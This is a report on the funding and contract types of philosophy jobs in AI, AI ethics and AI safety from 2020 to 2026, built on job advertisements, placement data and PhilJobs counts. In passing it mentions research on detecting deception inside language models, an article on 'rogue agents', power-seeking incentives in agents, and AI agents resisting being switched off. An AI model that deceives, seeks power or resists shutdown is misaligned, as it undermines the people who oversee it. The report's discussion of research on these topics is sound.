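# Who pays for philosophers to work on AI safety: faculty posts, postdocs and philanthropic money, 2020 to 2026

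## Kinds of academic post and who pays for them

Philosophers who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether machines can think or understand, how people ought to use them, and what could go wrong as they grow more capable. Between 2020 and 2026, a growing share of the jobs that philosophy departments advertised were in this field. Foundations, private donors and AI companies also paid for posts during this period, many of them closer to AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The posts vary widely in how long they last. A professor with a permanent job can work on one problem for thirty years, while a researcher on a two-year contract has to start looking for another job well before the contract ends. Estimating how many of the philosophers now working on safety will still be doing so in five years therefore requires knowing what contracts they hold and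 who funds them.

### From doctorate to permanent post

An academic career in philosophy begins with a doctorate. In North America, the usual next goal is a tenure-track post, a faculty job that becomes permanent if the holder passes a review, usually after about six years. Graduates who do not find one right away often take a visiting or teaching job with an end date, or a postdoc, which is a research post of one to three years for people who have recently finished a doctorate. A postdoc gives them time to publish, which helps with the next application, but it does not guarantee another job.

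Fewer than half of philosophy PhDs get a permanent academic job. Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis, a project that tracks graduates of mainly English-language doctoral programs, has records for 6,314 people who finished between 2014 and 2024. Its co-director, Carolyn Dicey Jennings, reports in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* that 40 percent of them were in permanent academic jobs, 34 percent in temporary ones and 17 percent outside academia. The project could not trace the rest. The 40 percent may be a little high because Jennings included anyone who had ever held a permanent academic job, but it is also lowered by the newest graduates, who had had hardly any time to find one.

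Jennings found that, among philosophy PhD graduates with permanent jobs, the largest group had held no postdoc or other temporary academic job first. In *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs*, Kino Zhao used the same project's data on people who graduated from 2015 on and found a mean of about 1.4 years between the doctorate and the first tenure-track job. That average leaves out everyone who never got such a job, and 41.9 percent of the employment outcomes in Zhao's data were temporary academic posts.

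Tenure gives the successful candidate job security. Under the American rules, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) helped to write in 1940 and restates in *Tenure*, a tenured appointment needs no yearly renewal. The university can end it only for adequate cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closing of a program. The probation before tenure may last at most seven years. Tenure is meant to protect academic freedom, so that a professor can publish a conclusion that powerful people dislike and keep the job. Only about 21 percent of American academic staff now have tenure, by the AAUP's figures. British universities offer permanent lectureships instead, and Zhao counts these with the tenure-track posts.

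Most permanent posts are funded through a faculty line, a continuing position in the department's budget that the university normally refills when the holder leaves. A line in the philosophy of AI can continue after its first holder leaves, but the department does not have to keep it in that subject.

Two jobs advertised in 2025 show how the contracts differ. In September, the University of Michigan's advertisement *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* offered a post for a tenure-track assistant professor or a tenured professor, teaching four courses a year. Earlier that year, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign (2025) offered a one-year postdoc in the ethics or philosophy of AI, with three introductory courses to teach and a salary of at least $62,000. A second year would depend on funding, student enrollments and the postdoc's performance.

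Job sites' labels do not always make clear what sort of contract a philosopher would be signing. PhilJobs, the main English-language site for academic philosophy jobs, has a category for "tenured, continuing or permanent" posts. In mid-November 2026, that category in PhilJobs' *All active job listings* included professorships with tenure, but also a lectureship in AI ethics marked "NTT", for non-tenure-track. The University of Bristol's *Research Associate in Longtermism* (2025) gave the contract type as "Permanent" and, further down the page, as "Open ended with 24 months fixed funding". The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, provided the money for a project on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. The university did not explain what would happen to the post after the 24 months of funding ended.

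### Four sources of pay

Universities most often pay for permanent posts from their own budgets, which come from tuition fees, public subsidy and other general income. The department has to argue for the post, usually based on its teaching needs, but once the post is approved, the salary does not depend on any one outsider's interest in the subject. Universities also use this budget for short-term posts.

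With a grant, by contrast, an outside funder awards a sum for a stated project, the university hires someone to carry it out, and the post ends when the award does. The University of Exeter's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow* is an example from April 2026. It is a "Leverhulme funded post" on a project about AI systems that do science, running from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2030. Public money can also fund such posts. In 2025 the University of Oxford advertised a fixed-term research fellowship, four-fifths in philosophy and one-fifth in computer science, on a project about children's agency in the age of AI, with support from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Grants can also buy research time for philosophers who already have permanent posts, which creates no new job.

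To endow a post, a donor gives the university a capital sum to invest, and the yearly income pays the salary. A professorship funded this way is called an endowed chair, and it can in principle last forever if the original sum was large enough. Endowed chairs often carry the donor's name, but universities also put donors' names on posts that a gift supports for only a few years, so the name alone is weak evidence of an endowment.

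Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dominates philanthropic funding of AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By September 2026 it had given away $7 billion, most of it the couple's, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Other donors' share has grown somewhat, and *2025 Letter from the CEO*, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), put it at over $200 million of the more than $1 billion directed in 2025. Coefficient Giving has funded work on AI risk since 2015. Berger told Smith that the case then rested on a low probability of a very big outcome. Such reasoning is common in effective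 altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible using reason and evidence, and the founders sympathized with the movement. Coefficient Giving (2025) also argues that AI firms spend too little on safety because they compete for the immediate rewards of new capabilities while other people bear much of the risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated its AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder. These grants cover far more than philosophy, including $36 million awarded that November to the technical group Redwood Research.

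The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, can employ a philosopher directly, normally with no end date but without tenure, or give money to a university or nonprofit that does the hiring. Company money and philanthropy may soon be hard to tell apart. Nan Ransohoff of the payments firm Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, together with Anthropic's founders and employees, holds about $370 billion in assets meant for philanthropy, much of which depends on the two firms selling shares to the public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if that money arrives, the budget for outside scrutiny of AI will rise and fall with the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. An independent foundation could then fund a philosopher's post with money that came indirectly from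 an AI company.

### Philosophy of AI, AI ethics, AI safety and AI welfare

Philosophy of AI is the widest label. A typical question is whether a language model understands the words it produces. Brown University's November 2024 posting for a *Mellon Postdoctoral Research Associate in the Philosophy of AI* listed philosophy of mind, cognitive science, language and science, ethics, "and other areas".

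AI ethics is mostly about systems already in use and the people they affect. One question is whether a court may rely on software that makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment, which means making those systems' aims match what people intend. In August 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, recruited philosophers with a posting titled *Research Fellow*. One of its sample questions was how to build agents that pursue a broad set of goals without giving them an incentive to seek power.

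AI welfare concerns what people may do to AI systems, rather than what AI systems may do to people, and whether AI systems can be harmed in a way that matters morally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we may never be certain whether they can, because the answer depends both on whether AI systems are conscious and on whether a being has to be conscious to have welfare.

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI as safety research, including work on bias and privacy. They concede that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The narrower sense is closer to what most safety funders have had in mind, so it is the one that matters for tracking their money. Even the broad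 definition excludes a good deal of philosophical work on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples are work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed, and on how technology might help people flourish. Work on whether a language model understands its words need not be about harm either.

An advertisement for a post in the philosophy of AI is weak evidence that the employer wants work on ethics or safety. Philosophy departments state an area of specialization (AOS), in which the candidate must do research, and an area of competence (AOC), which the candidate must be able to teach. A philosopher of language who has never written about risk can qualify for a post whose AOS is "Philosophy of AI". Some employers accept an even broader range of candidates. The University of Hong Kong's *Post-doctoral Fellow in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* was open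 to every area of specialization. Conversely, a department that never mentions safety may still hire someone who works on it.

Demand for ethics also doesn't show demand for safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Only 9.5 percent used vocabulary from both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author links joined people in the same category. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of those repeat authors had used both vocabularies somewhere in their work. Most are also computer scientists, and philosophers may mix more. Still, departments hiring in ethics and departments hiring in safety draw on largely different people.

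### Three questions for every post

Three facts show whether a job is a lasting place for a philosopher to work on AI safety: whether the contract ends, who pays, and whether the employer or the funder named safety or welfare as the subject. Occasionally a single page gives all three, though philosophy departments rarely provide this much detail. King's College London (2025) advertised a postdoc in "technical AI safety" on a fixed-term contract to 31 October 2027, and named the Open Philanthropy grant that would pay for it. The job was in the informatics department and involved detecting deception and other bad intentions inside language models.

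The payer is nearly always the hard part to identify, because employers write job advertisements for applicants, who need to know the salary, duties and closing date but can apply without knowing where the money comes from. The University of Hong Kong's *Postdoctoral fellow* (2025) offered two years of work "focused on AI welfare" but named no funder. A later advertisement from the same university, *Postdoctoral Fellow in Faculty of Arts*, offered two years "subject to performance and funding", which could equally describe an outside grant or a tight faculty budget.

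A job with an end date isn't necessarily funded by a grant. In May 2026, André Curtis-Trudel (2026) announced in *1-year postdoc in AI ethics at Cincinnati* a one-year fellowship supported by the University of Cincinnati's College of Arts and Sciences. The fellow would work in a research center with funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, so a reader who knew only about the center would probably have assumed that the agency was paying for the fellowship. Nor does calling a post permanent mean that the university pays for it, since Bristol's "permanent" post is funded by charity money.

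Donors' names only partly show how a post is funded. Brown's postdoc has "Mellon" in its title, presumably for the Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the humanities, but the department did not say whether the money was a grant or income from an old gift. Illinois asked applicants to put "Barry postdoc application" in the subject line of their emails and made renewal depend on available funding. This suggests a private gift but does not reveal its terms.

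An employer sometimes pays philosophers with money it received from someone else. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety advertised fellowships that each came with a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing. The Center is a nonprofit that relies on donations, but it did not say in the advertisement whose money would fund the fellows.

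## Thirteen years of philosophy job advertisements

In June 2026, Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University who has published statistics on the philosophy job market for years, searched PhilJobs for mentions of AI from 2013 onward. He found them in about 1 percent of the jobs posted in 2013 and 16 percent of those posted in 2025 (Lassiter 2026, *AI in the philosophy job market*).

Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, had asked Lassiter for the numbers. A reporter had asked Weinberg whether AI was becoming dominant in philosophy, and he had only impressions to offer. When he introduced Lassiter's analysis on the site, he warned that a new field gets more attention than its size warrants because people hear about every new journal, prize and research group. He thought much of the activity in the philosophy of AI was "catch-up" with older areas of applied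 philosophy such as bioethics.

### How Lassiter counted

Lassiter used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to collect and analyze the data. The search keywords included AI, machine learning, neural networks, natural language processing, robotics and language models. A job counted if its specializations mentioned AI "in some capacity", so the total includes posts for specialists in the philosophy of AI and posts for which AI was one of several acceptable fields.

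Lassiter audited his keyword search results for flagged advertisements that had nothing to do with AI (false positives) and AI-related ones the search had overlooked (misses). He removed 27 false positives, including 15 from Wake Forest University and three from Minerva. From a sample of the remaining flagged advertisements, he estimated that about 11 percent were also false positives, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 19 percent. Most of these dated from 2013 to 2018, when the keyword matching was less precise.

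Most of the missed advertisements used phrases that were not on the original list, such as "algorithmic fairness", "explainability" and "trustworthy AI". A second search recovered 32 of them. Lassiter estimated the remaining miss rate at about 2 percent, with an interval of 1 to 4 percent, and the number of AI advertisements still missing from the whole period at 100 to 280.

Nate Meyvis replied three weeks later on his website, in *AI and the job market for philosophers* (Meyvis 2026). He asked what the language model had contributed if keywords sorted the advertisements, since a keyword search doesn't require generative AI. He recommended labeling the 2026 advertisements by hand, because there were only a couple of hundred so far. He also expected the flagged advertisements to involve AI in very different ways. A department that mentions algorithmic bias may have no interest in the generative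 systems that most people now mean by AI.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Lassiter writes that the false positives and misses partly offset each other, and that readers should treat each year's figure as uncertain by about 10 to 15 percent. How much they offset each other depends on how common AI advertisements were that year, because his two error rates apply to different groups of advertisements.

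The 11 percent is a share of the advertisements that the search flagged, while the 2 percent must be a share of the far larger group that it did not flag. If Lassiter had meant 2 percent of all AI advertisements, 100 to 280 missed advertisements would imply a total of 5,000 to 14,000, but the entire PhilJobs database held only about 14,600 jobs in November 2026.

By Lassiter's rates, 11 percent of the advertisements that the search flagged were false positives, and 2 percent of those it did not flag were AI advertisements that it missed. Misses therefore outnumbered false positives in any year when the search flagged less than about 15 percent of all advertisements. The table applies these rates to an imaginary year with 1,000 advertisements.

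| Share flagged | Flagged | False positives | Misses | Corrected count | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in 2013) | 10 | 1.1 | 19.8 | 28.7 | 2.9% |
| 8% | 80 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 89.6 | 9.0% |
| 16% (as in 2025) | 160 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 159.2 | 15.9% |

The errors cancel almost exactly for 2025. Even with both rates at the unfavorable ends of their intervals, the share stays between about 14 and 18 percent, which fits Lassiter's margin. The corrected share for 2013 is nearly three times the reported one, because the errors in that year hardly cancel.

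The 2013 correction is probably too large, because the error rates were not constant. Lassiter places most of the false positives in the early years, while the missed phrases became common only toward the end of the 2010s, so most misses are probably in later years. Both adjustments would make the growth steeper than it is in the table. But even if the true share in 2013 was 3 percent, it had grown fivefold by 2025.

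### A larger share of fewer jobs

The share peaked in 2020, fell, and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the peak to the release that year of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which drew a good deal of press attention, and to the pandemic, which disrupted hiring.

The pandemic explains more of it. Daily Nous' *Much Fewer Academic Philosophy Jobs Advertised This Season* (2020) reported Lassiter's count of 126 jobs posted on PhilJobs that autumn, against 267 by the same point in 2019 and 270 in 2018. Tenure-track advertisements were down 73 percent, while postdocs had hardly declined. When the total halves, a field with the same number of jobs doubles its share. Daily Nous' *The Job Market is Back, Baby!* (2021) reported that the market had roughly returned to its earlier level. Lassiter notes that the number of AI jobs stayed the same while the total grew in 2021 and 2022, so the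 dip in their share after 2020 does not show that departments had lost interest in AI.

Meyvis points out that, on Lassiter's chart of absolute numbers, AI's share rose between 2023 and 2025 because the total number of jobs fell. Fifty AI jobs are 10 percent of 500 jobs but 16 percent of 312. The number of AI openings barely changed in those two years, while other philosophers had fewer jobs to apply for. Over the full 13 years the number of AI jobs did grow, and Lassiter's conclusion that the field has become much more important to employers stands, but AI's share is a poor guide to how many new posts there have been since 2023.

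Some people gave figures higher than 16 percent. Brian Leiter, a philosopher who runs a widely read blog about the profession, cited Lassiter's analysis when he said that "more than 20%" of job advertisements now mention AI. He was most likely using the 2026 figure, which covered only the first months of the year. A commenter on Daily Nous put the share for the year so far at "well over a quarter", but that included the philosophy of technology.

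The first half of the year is an unusual time to measure. In *Secondary Job cycle, January - June 2024*, Lassiter averaged about a decade of advertisements for all philosophy jobs and found that the two halves of the year differ sharply:

| Average number of jobs advertised | Fixed-term | Tenure-track |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 157 | 33 |
| July to December | 145 | 184 |

A figure for early 2026 thus leaves out the season when departments advertise most of their tenure-track jobs. It is also based on few advertisements. If there were 200, as Meyvis's "couple hundred" suggests, a difference of ten AI jobs would change the share by five percentage points.

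The trend has at least not reversed in the autumn 2026 hiring season. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, counted more than a dozen philosophy departments that had announced searches for AI-focused tenure-track faculty by mid-October, including those at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology. She did not give the total number of tenure-track searches, so her count does not show what share were AI-focused.

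### Permanent and temporary posts

Lassiter thinks the contracts are evidence that departments regard AI as a long-term investment. Since 2015, junior posts have made up more than half of the AI jobs advertised. He adds that 2016 was the last complete year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones.

Most new junior jobs in the philosophy of AI could still be temporary, even though Lassiter says that tenure-track posts outnumber fixed-term ones, because Lassiter lists postdocs separately and they are temporary too. For example, if universities advertised 30 tenure-track posts, 20 fixed-term lectureships and 25 postdocs in a year, 45 of the 75 jobs would be temporary.

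The separation matters a great deal across the whole job market. PhilJobs records a job's category and contract type in different fields, and typically lists a postdoc as "Fixed term". In 2024, Lassiter compared contract types for all philosophy jobs, counting postdocs as fixed-term, and found more fixed-term than tenure-track advertisements throughout the previous ten years. His averages add up to 302 fixed-term and 217 tenure-track advertisements a year. Fixed-term jobs were also growing faster, while the number of tenure-track jobs in the main autumn season was flat. Tenure-track jobs and postdocs were the two largest groups in autumn 2023, according to *2023 Philosophy Primary Job Cycle Report* (Lassiter 2024).

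AI may differ from the rest of philosophy. Since 2016, tenure-track posts in AI have at least kept pace with lectureships and other fixed-term jobs that are not postdocs. Lassiter's statement about 2016 does not show whether they outnumber all temporary posts, including postdocs.

His inference about investment is also weaker for postdocs than for faculty, since somebody other than the department may be paying for them. In his 2024 analysis, Lassiter guessed that postdocs had multiplied across philosophy either because more philosophers were winning grants or because foundations and private donors were giving departments money for them, but he stressed that he did not know. If either guess is right for AI, the number of postdocs could fall quickly if funders lost interest, and departments would have no say in it.

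Job sites label contracts loosely, which adds some noise to any such count. PhilJobs listed a postdoc in the philosophy of AI as "Contract type open", and it listed *Assistant or Associate Professor of Instruction*, a renewable three-year teaching post at the University of Texas at San Antonio, under permanent jobs.

### Where the jobs are

Three places stand out in Lassiter's data: the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. The ranking of individual universities changed considerably after 2020.

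Lassiter cautions that this ranking does not reflect philosophy hiring worldwide. Universities outside the English-speaking world use PhilJobs only sometimes, and many hire through government systems or regional sites, such as the pan-European Jobs in Philosophy. He did not search these because of the languages involved and because he could not be sure of finding everything. Countries whose universities recruit internationally in English will therefore look more active than those that advertise at home in their own languages. Hong Kong's place near the top is still striking for a city with so few universities, and much of the hiring there has been for fixed-term research posts.

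Even within PhilJobs, totals depend on whether one counts jobs or listings, because one advertisement can offer several posts. In November 2026 the site had 278 active jobs in 217 listings. Counting listings greatly understates hiring by a university that advertises a group of postdocs in a single listing.

### Why departments advertise in AI

Philosophers had noticed the change well before Lassiter measured it. In autumn 2023, Daily Nous' *The Demand for “AI & Philosophy” Hires & Expertise* reported that over 20 jobs on PhilJobs that season listed AI among the desired areas of specialization or competence. Twenty would be about 6 percent of the 329 fixed-term and tenure-track jobs in an average autumn in Lassiter's data. That is a rough minimum, because the season was not over.

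The site suggested that administrators hoped to use a fashionable subject to attract students and research money, and that companies and government agencies were paying for more research on AI. Dozens of philosophers responded, several of whom had seen such decisions made. Shay Allen Logan wrote that a dean would be "vastly more receptive" to a proposal for a post related to AI than to almost any other in philosophy. Logan guessed that many of these jobs would not otherwise have existed. If so, AI was not simply taking posts from ethics or metaphysics. A former head of philosophy at a small college that had since closed its philosophy program, writing anonymously, described administrators who followed the news for subjects they could sell to prospective students.

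Three years later, department chairs described the same pressures on the record. Joshua Thurow, who chairs philosophy and classics at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told Palmer that many departments struggle to get any hire approved and that AI is what "every university is excited about right now". His department had just made its first tenure-track hire in years. Cameron Buckner, who has held an endowed chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida since 2024, said his department easily fills its undergraduate course on ethics, data and technology.

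Student demand cannot be the whole explanation. A commenter on Lassiter's analysis objected that a department does not need a research specialist to teach one course on the philosophy of AI, yet nearly all the advertisements are for research specialists. In the 2023 discussion, Richard Yetter Chappell wondered why universities did not give their existing ethicists research leave to retrain. Another commenter replied that, at some state colleges, a department that offered to cover AI with its current staff would lose the new post, because the administration would be glad to save the money. This gives departments a reason to present AI as work that only a new hire can do.

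These explanations imply different payers. If enrollments and deans' enthusiasm are driving the growth, most of the new posts should be faculty jobs on university budgets. If outside funding is driving it, as the commenter who gave the figure of over a quarter supposed, more of them should be postdocs and other fixed-term posts. Both probably contribute. Chairs and former chairs gave firsthand accounts, mostly about faculty hires. The evidence for outside money in these discussions is weaker and consists of general remarks about research funding and guesses.

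### Who fills the posts

Demand has grown rapidly, and Leiter predicted "a lot of weak appointments" because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Meyvis agreed that almost no one understands the full range of relevant issues, but he pointed out that this is also true outside philosophy, because generative AI is so new. He thought that the subject needs philosophical work, and that philosophers have often provided intellectual leadership when everyone was ignorant.

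Some departments have hired people with no record in the field. Nick Byrd wrote in the 2023 discussion on Daily Nous that he had no publications on AI when he accepted a tenure-track job whose listed research areas included the ethics of AI. He still had none, though he taught some of the topics. Byrd suspected that some departments mention AI mainly to get administrators to approve a post. Catherine Stinson, who has worked in the field for years, advises graduating students to get one line on their CV that mentions AI and then apply.

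Such appointments are not necessarily weak. Emily Sullivan, who handles AI submissions for a philosophy of science journal, said that finding qualified reviewers was no harder than in a number of other subfields. Stinson, commenting more than two years after the original discussion, thought there were many more qualified people than before. These are impressions, but journal editors and regular reviewers see more of the field's work than most people do.

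Several commenters compared the situation with bioethics in the 1970s. Regina Rini recalled that organ transplants and in vitro fertilization had alarmed the public, and that philosophy departments rushed to hire people to teach medical ethics, only some of whom were fully qualified. One founder of the field had written a dissertation on the philosophy of language. Demand later leveled off but didn't collapse, and most large departments still expect to have someone who can teach the subject. Rini expected AI ethics to follow the same path, with a shortage of trained people for about five years, until around 2028, and then a lasting place in the curriculum.

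If she is right, most of the faculty posts will outlast the current excitement, but there will be fewer openings once large departments have hired the one specialist they want. Someone who finishes a doctorate on AI in 2030 could face a crowded job market in a well-established field, as bioethicists do now.

Unlike in the 1970s, universities now offer postdocs in which philosophers can retrain. A commenter noted that the early bioethicists went straight from their doctorates into faculty jobs and had about six years before the tenure decision to become experts in something else. A postdoc lets philosophers do some of that learning before they take a faculty job, and outside funders can pay for it.

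### Funders, research and safety

Lassiter's count does not separate posts funded by philanthropic grants from those funded by a university's own budget. The PhilJobs search form has fields for job category, contract type, location, and areas of specialization and competence, but none for funder.

Advertisements also don't show how long the person hired will work on AI, which could be a whole career or less than a year. One commenter on Lassiter's analysis advised job-seekers to publish just enough on AI to list it as a specialization, then return to their preferred research once hired, as far as their teaching duties allow. Tenure would protect that choice, so even the holder of a permanent post in the philosophy of AI may end up writing about something else.

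Lassiter sorted the AI jobs by area of specialization, including ethics, mind, logic and the philosophy of computation. Many advertisements fall under several areas. About 14 percent also mention the philosophy of technology, an older tradition that draws on thinkers such as Heidegger and Arendt, and he regrets that employers show so little interest in it. None of these areas corresponds to AI safety, so readers cannot pick out the safety posts from the total.

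The jobs closest to safety may also be the least likely to appear on PhilJobs. *EA research organizations should post jobs on PhilJobs.org*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged the movement's research organizations to advertise there, arguing that philosophers suit much of their work and badly need jobs. PhilJobs accepts employers outside universities, and the AI firm Cycorp had used it for years. Since the appeal was made, the effective altruism organizations were presumably not already doing the same, so Lassiter's count probably omits some of the nonprofit jobs in which philosophers work on safety full-time.

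## Faculty and postdoc advertisements in 2025 and 2026

Palmer's count of autumn 2026 searches lacks a total, but the listings on PhilJobs provide one. On 10 November 2026 the site had 211 active listings, of which 37 (18 percent) mentioned AI in the job title, the area of specialization or the area of competence. That share is slightly above Lassiter's figure for 2025, although he searched for more keywords.

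| Contract type on PhilJobs | All listings | Listings mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track | 93 | 26 | 28% |
| Tenured, continuing or permanent | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Open | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Fixed-term | 79 | 7 | 9% |
| Total | 211 | 37 | 18% |

At least in the main hiring season, AI jobs are much more likely than other philosophy jobs to be tenure-track. The site's other listings included 72 fixed-term jobs and 67 tenure-track ones. The AI listings included 26 tenure-track jobs and 7 temporary ones in total. Six of those seven were postdocs, which Lassiter had counted separately.

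The lead is probably smaller over a whole year. In late April 2026, 13 of the newest 100 listings on PhilJobs mentioned AI. Six of those were fixed-term, five were tenure-track, one was a continuing post and one had an open contract type.

Few of the November jobs are permanent from the start. Seventeen of the 26 tenure-track listings are for assistant professors only, and someone who starts such a job in August 2027 would usually come up for tenure around 2033. Six are open to associate or full professors. The other three are an assistant teaching professorship, a lectureship and a group of posts with no stated rank. One of the 26 appears to be the University of Hong Kong's *Professor/Associate Professor on tenure terms or tenure-track Assistant Professor in Philosophy*, and that university first appoints its assistant professors for three years.

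### How much AI the jobs involve

Meyvis suspected that job advertisements would involve AI in very different ways, and the November listings did. One department wanted an assistant professor with "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" as both specialization and competence. Another wanted an epistemologist and would accept AI as one of five possible teaching areas. A third wanted a specialist in consciousness who also knew a relevant science, and listed AI as one of six examples.

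At least six of the 26 tenure-track listings were open to candidates who had done no work on AI. A seventh, a "cluster hire" of several people, is for AI that models "the Physical World and Living Systems", which sounds like a search for scientists who use AI as a tool. In the other 19, about 20 percent of all tenure-track listings, the employer required or preferred some connection to AI. That share is still more than twice as high as among fixed-term listings, even though the fixed-term figure includes a lectureship for which the ability to teach AI was only "helpful".

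The count also misses relevant jobs. Two departments advertised tenure-track jobs in the philosophy of technology, and another employer advertised a postdoc in the ethics of computing, but none of these advertisements used the word AI. The London School of Economics (LSE) advertised postdocs in its Global Priorities Research Group without naming a specialization. More than 30 of the 79 fixed-term listings were similarly open to any specialization, so philosophers of AI will probably get some of those jobs. Because the table records only what employers asked for, the gap it shows between tenure-track and fixed-term jobs may be wider than the gap in the work people end up doing.

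A new PhD with no work on AI is at a disadvantage for about a fifth of the tenure-track jobs, because those employers ask for it. Stinson's advice to get one line about AI on the CV is therefore easy to understand.

### Listings that mention safety

The newest 100 PhilJobs listings on 16 October and on 12 November include seven AI jobs that were not on the site on 10 November, because they had already closed or had not yet opened. Together, the three dates give 44 different AI listings: 31 tenure-track, 3 tenured or permanent, 2 of open contract type and 8 fixed-term. This is a minimum for the autumn, because the October sample covers only the newest 100 of 219 active listings, and some of the older ones may have closed before November.

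Only two of the 44 listings mention safety, and none mentions alignment or AI welfare. Ethics is much more common. In 14 of the 37 listings from 10 November, employers ask for the ethics of AI or of a wider field that includes AI.

One of the two safety listings, from 15 October, is for a tenure-track assistant or associate professor in "AI Ethics or Safety". PhilJobs does not show employers in its index. The "or" means that candidates could qualify with work on biased software alone or on catastrophic risk alone. Roytburg and Miller found that mostly separate groups of researchers work on these topics, at least in computing, so the hiring committee may have to compare candidates who have little in common. Even so, this is the only one of the 31 tenure-track listings in which the employer offered safety as a specialization.

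The other is a fixed-term job for an "Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellow". Its five listed specializations begin with philosophy and computer science and end with "AI Safety & Governance". The employer is almost certainly Harvard, because Harvard's *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy 2025-2026* has the same program name.

### What departments wanted from new faculty

Full advertisements give more detail than index entries, which have only a few words about each job. In the previous season's full advertisements, for jobs starting in 2026, Michigan, Ohio State and the LSE described what they were looking for in some detail, and none mentioned AI safety, alignment or an outside funder.

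The University of Michigan was especially interested in people who combine the philosophy of AI with cognitive science or ethics, including the social and political side of AI. The job was one of four new AI posts, with the others in linguistics, psychology and psychiatry. Michigan wanted a philosopher who could work with those departments, and all four new professors could join its institute for cognitive science. Someone who studies whether language models have beliefs would fit this group very well. A philosopher who works on safety could apply under ethics, but their work might overlap less with psychiatry.

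Ohio State University advertised for an assistant professor in the philosophy of AI, which it defined as covering the nature of AI, the linguistic and mental capacities of artificial systems, and related epistemological, ethical and political issues. The department had 16 tenure-track faculty and did not list AI among its research strengths. It also welcomed candidates who could strengthen other areas, from logic to the history of philosophy. Only one of the two writing samples it requested had to concern the philosophy of AI, so a philosopher of mind with one very good paper on AI could have been a strong candidate.

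The London School of Economics required even less specialization. In its advertisement, *Assistant Professor*, the department left the area of philosophy open and asked for research with a "substantial connection" to AI. It interpreted this broadly, with examples including AI and logic, AI and the philosophy of science, and AI and the philosophy of law. The salary was at least £68,087.

A philosopher who works on safety could have applied for any of these three jobs. A decision theorist who asks when an AI agent would have reason to resist being switched off could have met the LSE's requirement through logic and formal methods. But the departments gave such a person no advantage over someone who studies the meaning of chatbots' words.

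Other departments used similarly broad descriptions. The University of Southern California sought an assistant, associate, or full professor specializing in "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence", and the University of Miami sought an assistant or associate professor specializing in "Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence". The University of South Carolina advertised a nine-month, tenure-track assistant professorship in "Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence".

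Departments advertise AI jobs under different areas of philosophy. PhilJobs lets employers file a job under standard categories. Ohio State University chose philosophy of mind, cognitive science, computing and applied ethics. The University of Southern California chose the same four and added social and political philosophy. The University of Miami chose epistemology, metaphysics, mathematics and science, along with ethics and applied ethics. A search for AI jobs only under philosophy of mind would have missed Miami's.

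### University plans and donors' money

Several universities tied the new job to a larger plan. Michigan's plan was the group of four posts. Oregon State University sought a tenure-track assistant professor in the ethics of AI and robotics as part of a group of hires in "Field Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". Rice University's *Assistant Professor, Ethics of Technology and Artificial Intelligence* would "help lead a growing initiative" in the ethics of new technologies and responsible AI. Baylor University expected its *Assistant or Associate Professor of Philosophy, Tenure-Track*, starting in August 2027, to contribute to "larger institutional initiatives".

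Such plans suggest that the universities' central administrations provided the money, which would fit what Thurow and Logan said about deans and AI. But a university can also start an initiative with a private gift or a grant, and a job advertisement need not mention that. Oregon State said that its post supported a university initiative called Prosperity Widely Shared, but the name doesn't indicate the source of the money.

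The plans also influence what kind of philosopher gets the job. The new colleagues study minds and language at Michigan and build robots at Oregon State, where a specialist in the ethics of robotics is an obvious choice. Rice left the area of specialization open, listed the ethics of technology and AI as an area of competence, and gave particular weight to candidates who could also cover epistemology or the philosophy of science. It also wanted excellence in public communication, which makes sense because the person hired will help lead an initiative. A large safety group in a computer science department might similarly lead a university to hire a philosopher of safety, but none of these four described such a partner.

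Endowed chairs played little part in AI hiring in autumn 2026. On 10 November, six PhilJobs listings had "endowed" in the job title. Their subjects included bioethics, the history of philosophy, and democracy and constitutional government. None mentioned AI, although two were open to any specialization and could go to someone who works on it. Donors do sometimes endow chairs in AI, such as Buckner's in Florida.

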